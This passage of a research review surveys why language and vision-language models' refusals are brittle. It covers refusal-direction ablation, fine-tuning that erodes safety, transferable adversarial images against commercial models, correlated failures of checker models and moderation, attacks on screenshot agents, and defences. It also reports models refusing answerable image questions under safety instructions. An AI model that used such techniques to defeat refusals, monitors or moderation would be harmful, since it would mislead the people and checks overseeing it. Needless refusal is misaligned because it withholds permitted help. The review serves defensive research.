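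If this is right, shallowness comes from the training method rather than the model's representations, and different training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and then turned into refusals. The rate of harmful completions after five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. An optimised text attack still worked some of the time, but its success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

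Later work has deepened refusals in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on preferences in stages, which suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. Lyu and colleagues warn that depth alone isn't enough, because a model tends to continue harmful text wherever it appears in an answer. Training should therefore teach the model to return to a refusal from any point.

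### Refusal directions

Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, a direction that separates the average activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Removing this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to one model to list the benefits of yoga.

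This suggests that safety training adds a thin link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. But the experiment compared different requests in one model. It didn't compare the model before and after safety training, so it can't show how much the training left unchanged.

Refusal now seems to involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although they share a common core. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals given because the model lacks an ability or needs more information. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. It also reports Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal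 while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar while the model was answering. As a harmful answer went on, the model's activations showed more and more clearly that it was harmful. This signal was much clearer at inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn than in the answer's own text. Ordinary refusal training therefore does seem to leave much in place, as in the third premise, but what remains includes an ability to recognise harm that better training could use.

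### Later training can undo refusals

Refusals can weaken even when a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two safety-tuned models on common datasets of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that received GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating.

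| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (text) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (text) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 with a CLIP encoder | LLaVA's images and instructions | 0% | 18.8% |

The last row shows that turning a safety-tuned language model into a VLM can weaken its safety training. Training Llama 2 further on text alone did almost as much damage, so the extra training, rather than the images, probably causes much of it.

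Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only partly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, 250 examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 500 reduced it to 19.7%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before the Alpaca training. This supports the claim that more of the same training stops helping, but the model's original safety training also used human feedback, which these examples did not replace.

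Protecting the start of the answer works better. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning disturbs the first few tokens most, so they limited how much the probabilities of the first five could change. Training Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% without the limit but only to 3.2% with it, and the summaries were nearly as good. Fine-tuning doesn't always erode safety this much. Without the limit, Gemma's rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9% on three harmless datasets. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects the tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-tuned model and its base version, rather than tokens in particular positions.

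### Do refusals learned on text extend to images?

VLMs' refusals extend only partly to images, and least reliably when the picture itself conveys the harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, asked ten open VLMs for the steps of an activity shown in an image. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for pictures of harmful activities, and from 62% to 100% when the image contained a harmful request as written text. Some pictures may not have shown the harmful activity clearly, so answering wasn't necessarily a failure. But the gap suggests that VLMs refuse more readily when harm is expressed in words, even when the words arrive through the vision encoder.

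The researchers also searched each model for neurons that affected refusals of harmful text and found 48 to 130, about 0.01% of the total or less. Disabling them reduced refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, but the reduction was 8 points in one model and 87 in another. In some models, this mostly removed stock refusal phrases, not the decision to refuse. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new pictures. The models' responses to harmful pictures seem to depend on a more diffuse mechanism.

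Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text and not on the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, dispute this. They gave 17 open VLMs 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a blank white image. Testing five of the models with reasoning both on and off gave 22 settings. The researchers calculated each model's threshold for refusing as:

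$$c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A lower c means the model refuses more readily overall, regardless of how well it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests.

The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The smallest Qwen3-VL refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect in most settings.

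The two studies conflict less than the dispute suggests. Li and colleagues chose requests that models refuse very consistently, so adding an image could do little to change the result. The content of the text request seems to determine most clear-cut refusals, while the presence of any image changes how readily the model refuses.

Earlier studies of jailbreak images lacked a comparison with an ordinary picture, which Zhang and colleagues' results also help provide. A blank image raised compliance with harmful requests from about 5% to 10% on InternVL3.5 without reasoning, and lowered it from 23% to 8% on Gemma 3. The attack FORCE reached 66% and 75% on versions of these models. The presence of an image alone seems unable to explain such high rates, although the studies used different requests.

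Refusals can also fail to extend to new kinds of answer. Some VLMs can point to an object or draw a box around it, which lets robots and other software act on the result. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested five VLMs on 15,401 pairs of harmful requests, one asking for a written answer and the other for a point or box. On average, the models refused requests for a point or box 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. Fine-tuning the models to refuse such requests moved the requests' representations towards each model's refusal direction and barely moved those of harmless requests. So safety training can change how a model represents harmful requests when the training data covers them.

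### Gaps in training or flawed representations?

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attribute jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how models learn to refuse. The first is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it. The second is competing objectives, which arise when following an instruction or continuing a text fluently conflicts with refusing. Attacks based on these weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the requests they tested on leading models from early 2023, including GPT-4. They argue that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, because new abilities can create new gaps, and that safety training has to keep up with what a model can do.

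Angell and colleagues think the problem lies in the representations themselves, because training one model only on a second model's harmless answers made attacks developed on the first work better against the second. They conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable, and recommend separate systems, such as classifiers that check the model's answers. But their result also fits Wei and colleagues' explanation. Two models that represent requests similarly would probably generalise their refusals similarly, and so fail to refuse the same unusual requests.

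A better test is whether a model's representations still distinguish disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined this in a Llama 3.1 model that they had trained to refuse. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but disguised harmful requests overlapped with the harmless ones. This result seems to support Angell and colleagues, but it comes from a simplified projection of the activations, which could hide differences in other directions.

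They also found signs that the model could often handle the disguised requests. When they took the best of 128 answers instead of a single one, the attacks succeeded 60% less often on average. This is a generous test, because a model that refuses only 5% of the time has a 99.9% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries. Retraining gives stronger evidence that the flaw, though real in that model, was not permanent. Models trained to reason about each request before answering resisted these attacks much better, and training that acts directly on representations reduced the overlap.

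Another experiment tested whether more ordinary safety training is enough. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 trick questions, like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away (walking would leave the car at home). Most of the questions were unrelated to safety. The ordinary safety training used 5,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe or questionable answers on two sets of jailbreaks.

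| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.4% | 83% |
| Ordinary safety training | 37.8% | 83% |
| Trick questions | 50.0% | 72% |
| Trick questions, then safety training | 25.2% | 73% |

Ordinary safety training helped a lot on one set but not at all on the other, where only training on the trick questions helped. About 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, and the researchers didn't repeat the training without those questions. The result still favours Wei and colleagues' explanation, because training on trick questions reduced failures that training on ordinary refusals had missed.

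Similarly, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik, in which safety alignment was poor, had no reliable effect on refusals in any language, including those two. Earlier work had found that refusal directions carry over between languages, but all of its source languages had good safety alignment.

The two explanations may apply to different attacks. An attack that suppresses the refusal can succeed even if the model still represents the request as harmful, while disguising a request may keep the model from representing it as harmful at all. Neither explanation requires separately trained models to have converged on similar representations.

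### Why shared failures don't follow

Even if the first three premises were true, two models could represent a request identically and still differ in how strongly that representation leads to a refusal. Llama 3, for example, resisted nearly all of Wertheizer and colleagues' text attacks despite resembling more vulnerable models.

A brittle refusal can also fail in a way specific to one model. Schaeffer and colleagues found VLMs with safety training as easy to break as those without it, but their adversarial images almost never worked on other models. Models could also fail on the same requests because their training data has the same gaps, even if their representations are not similar. If every developer trained refusals only in English, for example, many models might fail to refuse in the same other languages.

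The argument that shared representations make safety fine-tuning brittle is strongest for models derived from the same parent model. But these models inherit the parent's refusal training as well as its representations, so their shared failures don't depend on separately trained models converging on similar representations.

### When the model misreads the picture

Recognition attacks can succeed without breaking a model's refusals. Suppose a website uses a VLM to reject photographs of weapons, and someone alters a photograph of a knife so that the model identifies it as a bowl of fruit. The model accepts the photograph because it applies the rule correctly to an image it has misidentified.

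More refusal training wouldn't correct this, because the language model gets information about the image only from the vectors it receives. If the developer freezes the vision encoder, training the language model can't change the encoder's representations, so the third premise must be true. Training the encoder too could change them, but ordinary refusal examples don't teach it to represent an altered image of a knife as a knife.

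The first two premises also fit recognition attacks better than jailbreaks. Vision encoders have much in common, and attacks developed on public encoders often work on safety-trained commercial models. Shared representations may well help explain these failures, but they are failures of perception, not of safety fine-tuning.

A model that misreads an image can have no reason to refuse, but a model can also refuse after reading the image correctly. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found that VLMs under safety instructions often declined to answer questions about pictures that they answered correctly under ordinary instructions. The visual evidence was still present inside the models, but the safety instructions changed the later processing that produces the answer.

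### Could safety methods carry over too?

If models learn similar representations, a safety method developed on one might work on others. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) reports mapping the structure behind refusals from one language model to another closely enough to switch off the second model's refusals. A similar mapping might help developers strengthen refusals, but this hasn't been shown. The mapping in *PRISM* also transferred a safety-related direction between models, but both models in each pair came from the same family.

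Training methods carry over too. The staged preference training described above deepened refusals in all three models tested. This is weaker evidence of convergence, because the same training could work on models that learn in similar ways even if their final representations differ. A better test would be to train a safeguard in one model, translate it into an unrelated one, and check whether the second model resists attacks it previously failed to refuse.

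Partial convergence could help developers more than attackers. A developer can compare its own model's activations with an open model's and learn a translation between them. An outsider attacking a closed model can't do this, so differences in internal coordinates could block an attack without blocking a safety method.

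## Can one attack make many deployed models fail together?

One attack can make many deployed models fail together, although we know little about how often this happens. A single altered image has made six commercial models describe the same wrong scene. Published success rates imply that many altered images fool most of the models they are tried on, but these rates don't show how often one image fools every model.

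### From success rates to joint failure

If an attack succeeds on 60% of images against each of five models, the same 60% might fool all five, or there might be no image that fools all five. The average success rate is 60% in both cases.

The attacks on five commercial models in August 2026 leave the same uncertainty. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports success rates of 55.7%, 61.4% and 59.6% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same 1,000 image pairs for each model. If the failures were independent, the share of images that fool all five would be the product of the rates:

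$$0.557\times0.614\times0.596\times0.756\times0.812\approx0.125$$

If the failures overlapped as much as possible, every image that fooled the most resistant model would fool the other four too.

| Overlap between failures | Images that fool all five | Images that fool none |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| As much as possible | 55.7% | 18.8% |

The five averages fit every row. The true rate at which all five models fail together is probably above 12.5%, because some image pairs are easier to attack than others and three of the models come from one company.

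The averages do guarantee that many images fool a majority of the models. Adding up the five rates shows that an image fools 3.335 models on average. Let q be the share of images that fool at least three. Those images fool at most five models each, and the rest fool at most two, so:

$$3.335 \le 5q + 2(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \ge 0.445$$

At least 44.5% of the images must therefore have fooled three or more of the five models. The same reasoning applies to *One Attack to Fool Them All*, whose attack averaged a 77.1% success rate on ten commercial models from ten companies. If all ten received the same images, at least 54% of the images fooled six or more of them.

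### Measurements of joint failure

Researchers have measured joint failure directly on ordinary inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems that classify text, speech or images, with three systems for each task. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than independent systems would. These are the results for recognising emotions in photographs of faces, with the outer columns calculated from each system's error rate:

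| Dataset | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | 3.8% | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| AFNET | 3.2% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| EXPW | 3.6% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| FER+ | 1.6% | 6.6% | 15.6% |

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed rate of shared failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently, which gives a ratio between four and six here. The observed rates lie roughly 35 to 60% of the way from the independent rate to the maximum possible rate. If the August 2026 failures overlapped to the same degree, between 28 and 39% of the images would have fooled all five models. This is only a rough guess, because ordinary mistakes may overlap differently from those caused by an attack.

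Improving one system did little to help with the inputs that all three systems got wrong. Toups and colleagues found that these inputs made up 27% of the mistakes a system could have corrected, but only 10% of the mistakes it did correct.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that knowing how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to tell how often all of them do. Suppose there are four equally common types of image. Model A fails on types 1 and 2, and model B on types 1 and 3. Model C could fail on types 1 and 4, or on types 2 and 3. In both cases, every pair fails together on a quarter of the images. But all three fail together on a quarter of the images in the first case and on none in the second.

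Estimating joint failure from pairs of models can make it look rarer than it is. Chen gave 67 language models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The gap is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems.

For attacks, the most direct measurement is in Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They ask how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models. If C(x′) is the set of models that an altered input x′ breaks, the answer for M models is the smallest k for which

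$$C(x'_1)\cup C(x'_2)\cup\dots\cup C(x'_k)$$

contains all M. One attack that breaks everything gives k = 1, while models with nothing in common give k = M. To estimate k, the researchers attack all the models at once, set aside those that break, attack the rest, and repeat. The estimate can be too high, because a better search might find attacks that break more models.

Researchers tested optimised text attacks on language models before and after training the models on a shared teacher's answers. Breaking a group of eight models from five developers took an average of 5.4 attacks before this training, 4.1 after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, the figures were 3.3, 3.1 and 1.7.

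Part of this decline may have occurred because further training weakened each model's refusals. But in a group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%. Training each model on a different teacher would show how much of the effect comes from sharing a teacher. The attacker also had access to every model in the group, so the study measures shared weaknesses, not transfer to unseen models.

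### Why models fail on the same inputs

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less accurate judgments would, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

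Developers of commercial AI models reuse public vision encoders, fine-tune the same released models, train on answers from the same teacher models, and collect much of the same data from the internet. Each of these can make their models' failures overlap, even if separately trained models have no general tendency to converge. For example, an attacker with a released model can use it to target models fine-tuned from it. Tan and colleagues point out that these can include models nobody has deployed yet.

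Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred language models on multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

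Across the 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. Convergence could explain why accurate models agree more, but so could errors in the answer key, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

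VLMs show a similar pattern. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so most of it remained even when the models came from different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models provided only about as much information as three independent models would.

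Models can make such mistakes without sharing an encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes questions on which three separately trained VLMs with different vision encoders gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the picture. Their language models had probably learned similar associations about what such pictures contain.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that how much of this counts as monoculture depends on how independence is defined and which models and questions are chosen. If one wrong option is especially plausible, unrelated models will often choose it, so random guessing is too low a baseline for their agreement. The choice of comparison matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters less to someone who relies on several models, because an image that fools all of them does the same damage whatever the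 cause.

### When one model checks another

Companies often use one model to check another's answers. The check fails when both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express how often two models both accept a false claim in terms of their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

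If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, they accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%.

The researchers found similar results when they paired models from different families. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's activations whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from another company.

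Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If k equally reliable judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 between nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

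These studies used ordinary inputs. An adversarial image also raises each model's error rate, so a model checking another's answer is less likely to be right. In the August 2026 test, the attack's success rates against Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash add up to 156.8%, so at least 56.8% of the images must have fooled both. If the failures were independent, 61.4% would have fooled both. The attack also steers both models towards the same wrong scene, so their descriptions would tend to confirm each other.

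### Content moderation

The clearest evidence that models fail together in a practical task comes from content moderation. *One Attack to Fool Them All* asked two commercial models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

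The study reports the two models separately, but if both judged the same pictures, these rates imply that at most 23.7% of the unaltered pictures and at least 89.9% of the altered ones got past both. A website that used the second model to check the first would therefore have caught very few additional altered pictures.

The researchers asked general-purpose models a moderation question and did not test a website's full moderation system. Such a system might also compare uploads with known images, consider the account's history or act on users' reports, and an adversarial image wouldn't necessarily defeat those measures.

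### Agents that act on screenshots

Some AI agents operate a computer by taking screenshots, which a VLM reads to decide where to click or what to type. Anyone who controls part of the screen, for example through an advertisement or a product photo, controls part of the model's input. If that input misleads the model, the agent can buy the wrong product or send a file to a stranger.

Image attacks on AI agents have worked in laboratory tests. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) made web agents pursue an attacker's goal by altering a single image on a page (*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*). Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made agents carry out harmful actions by placing altered patches on the screen, for instance in a desktop wallpaper (*Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*). The patches worked with different user requests and screen layouts.

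An agent usually needs the answer to a specific question about the screen, not a general description. Recognition attacks can make these answers wrong too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* tested six commercial models on questions about photographs, and its attack reduced their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. But the test didn't use screenshots, and causing a wrong answer is easier than causing a particular sequence of clicks.

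Joint failure would matter most if many people's agents visited the same page, because one altered image there could reach agents built on several different models. Switching to another provider might not protect a user. To measure this risk, researchers would need to show the same altered page to many agents and report how many took the same harmful action.

### Laboratory tests and real incidents

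All the attacks described here are laboratory demonstrations in which researchers chose the images and sent them straight to the models. On a real website, the image might be resized, compressed or cropped before a model receives it, and a person might notice the consequences.

None of these studies describes a real incident in which an adversarial image made several deployed models fail together. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the studies were designed to test attacks, not to collect incidents. Such an incident would also be hard to recognise, because the image can look ordinary, each company sees only its own model's mistakes, and a wrong description may look like any other error. To confirm one, companies would have to keep the images involved and compare them with one another.

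## Which defences reduce transfer, and what do they cost?

No defence works well against both kinds of attack. Robust vision encoders protect best against recognition attacks, but they lose some ordinary accuracy, and the same attack can still fool several of them. Classifiers that check a model's answers have the best published results against jailbreaks and now add only about 1% more computation, but those results are for text. Cleaning the image helps only a little against the strongest attacks, and methods that change a model's internal representations have mostly been tested on text.

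### Cleaning the image

A developer can process each image before the model receives it to destroy the perturbation while keeping the picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested six such methods against its own attack, IAU-FOA, using 100 image pairs on each of six commercial models.

| Cleaning method | What it does | Attack success rate |
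|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | 80.3% |
| Fewer colours | Rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Smooths differences between neighbouring pixels | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | Rebuilds the image with a trained network | 61.8% |
| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the median of a 3 × 3 block | 60.5% |
| DISCO | Rebuilds the image with a trained network | 58.7% |

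On average, the attack still succeeded 68.8% of the time. Rounding the colours does so little because sixteen levels between 0 and 255 are 17 apart, and the attacker may change a colour value by up to 16. A change of 16 moves the value to the next level about 94% of the time.

Cleaning worked better against weaker attacks. It reduced the success rate of M-Attack-v2, a successor to M-Attack, by a third (from 63.8% to 42.8%), but reduced IAU-FOA's by only a fifth. The brightness and colour changes in IAU-FOA's optimisation may also help its perturbations survive cleaning.

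The study doesn't report how cleaning affects ordinary images. A median filter would probably blur small print, making documents harder for a model to read.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) got more impressive results with random noise in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They attacked LLaVA directly, with full access to its weights, and added noise to each altered image before the model received it. LLaVA's scores rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and its performance on ordinary images hardly changed. The noise also moved the altered images' projected vectors back towards those of the originals, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71.

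These results probably overstate the protection against transferred images. A perturbation made for one model can depend on precise pixel values, while one that works on many models already works despite differences in encoders and image processing.

The main objection to cleaning is that attackers can prepare for it. If they expect noise, they can optimise the image over many noisy copies. Noise still helped when Malik and colleagues tried this attack, but they say it doesn't protect against attackers who know the defence fully and adapt to it.

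### Training encoders on adversarial images

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. For each training image x with question p and correct answer y, an inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation δ within the budget, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights θ to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y)\Big]$$

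Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every update requires a new attack. Developers can apply it to the vision encoder alone. FARE, for example, fine-tunes CLIP so that an altered image's vectors stay close to those the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. A developer can then put the fine-tuned encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Developers can also train an encoder adversarially from the start, on web-scale collections of images and captions, but they then have to train a VLM around it.

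Malik and colleagues compared these approaches in LLaVA. The caption scores in the table measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The answer scores measure accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The attacks used full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| LLaVA's vision encoder | Captions, ordinary images | Captions, attacked | Answers, ordinary images | Answers, attacked |
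|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with further adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial pretraining protected models much better than FARE did and reduced accuracy less. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) had already found that models given both robust pretraining and robust instruction tuning resisted attacks far better than models with fine-tuned encoders such as FARE, and performed close to ordinary LLaVA on unaltered images.

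The encoder has to be robust first. When Malik and colleagues kept ordinary CLIP frozen and trained only the projector and language model on adversarial images, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the strong attack still reduced accuracy to zero. This supports the earlier point that training the language model can't repair the encoder's errors.

These defences reduce accuracy on some tasks by more than the average scores show. On questions that require reading text in an image, accuracy fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with the pretrained encoder. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests on naturally difficult images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes a way to adapt the encoder that avoids much of the accuracy loss from standard adversarial fine-tuning.

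Robust encoders may also help against jailbreak images. Malik and colleagues found that their models, which had no training against jailbreaks, produced much less toxic text under direct image attacks.

Most of these tests don't measure transfer, though. They give the attacker full access to the model, which is more dangerous than access to only a surrogate, but they limit the perturbation to 8/255, half the usual limit in attacks on commercial models. A robust encoder could resist most transferred images at 8/255 and still fail at 16/255.

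### Do robust encoders fail together?

*VEAttack* (2025) tested transfer using ordinary CLIP and two versions fine-tuned for robustness, TeCoA and FARE. The researchers made untargeted adversarial images on each encoder and scored the captions that several VLMs wrote for them. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Images made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 |
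|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 |

The robust encoders blocked nearly all the damage from images made on ordinary CLIP. But images made on TeCoA damaged all four models, and worked better on FARE than FARE's own images did. Images made on either robust encoder also did more damage to MiniGPT-4, which has a different type of encoder, than images made on ordinary CLIP. (The MiniGPT-4 tests used a budget of 16/255, and the others 8/255.)

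The researchers suggest that small, fine-grained changes don't work on a robust encoder, so the attacker has to make larger changes to what the image represents, and these also affect other encoders. Yang and Zhou's results, described earlier, fit this explanation because images made on robust encoders contained more evidence of the target. A publicly available robust encoder therefore protects models that use it from ordinary attacks, but also gives attackers a better surrogate.

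This agrees with *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which found that robust classifiers are sensitive to changes in similar parts of an image. But TeCoA and FARE both started as CLIP, which could explain their shared weaknesses.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) offers a better test because it includes encoders with different origins. Attacks transferred well among the models with CLIP-based encoders, and between two models with large robust encoders from another family. They transferred little between the two groups, even though all the VLMs had the same language model. Related robust encoders seem to share weaknesses, but these results don't suggest that all robust encoders do.

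None of these studies compares the encoders' representations using CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap. Malik and colleagues found that a linear map could convert some robust encoders' vectors into CLIP's well enough to classify images using written labels. The map worked best for encoders whose adversarial pretraining used images and captions. This suggests that such encoders organise ordinary images somewhat as CLIP does, but it doesn't show whether they are more like one another than ordinary encoders are.

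### Changing how a model represents harmful requests

Other defences act inside the language model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method that disrupts the internal vectors behind harmful answers, so that the model can't continue such an answer even after an attack has got past its refusals. Let h_old be the original model's vector and h_new the defended model's. Training combines two losses:

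$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\big),\qquad L_{\text{harmless}}=\|h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\|_2$$

This turns the new vector at right angles to the old one on harmful examples and keeps the two close together on harmless ones.

The method also worked on a version of LLaVA under direct image attacks with a budget of 32/255. It cut compliance with 133 harmful requests by 84%, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability stayed within 0.5% of the original model's. However, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used a stronger attack on the input vectors of two defended language models and succeeded 100% of the time, compared with the 10 to 16% first reported. They didn't repeat the image test, but the 84% reduction may also be too optimistic.

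AnchorRep, the defence from Wertheizer and colleagues mentioned earlier, specifically aims to stop transfer by pushing a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model, the anchor. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor, uses only 30 harmful prompts and requires no adversarial examples. It minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{CKA}}+\alpha L_{\text{refusal}}+\beta L_{\text{coherency}}+\varepsilon L_{\text{KL}}+\delta L_{\text{LM}}$$

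- **L_CKA** is the CKA similarity between the defended model and the anchor at a middle layer, so lowering it pushes their representations apart.
- **L_refusal** turns the vectors for harmful prompts towards the model's own refusal direction.
- **L_coherency** keeps vectors close to those of the original model, with five times as much weight on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.
- **L_KL** keeps the probabilities of the model's next words unchanged on harmless prompts.
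- **L_LM** trains the model on written refusals. It is optional, for models that refuse too rarely to begin with.

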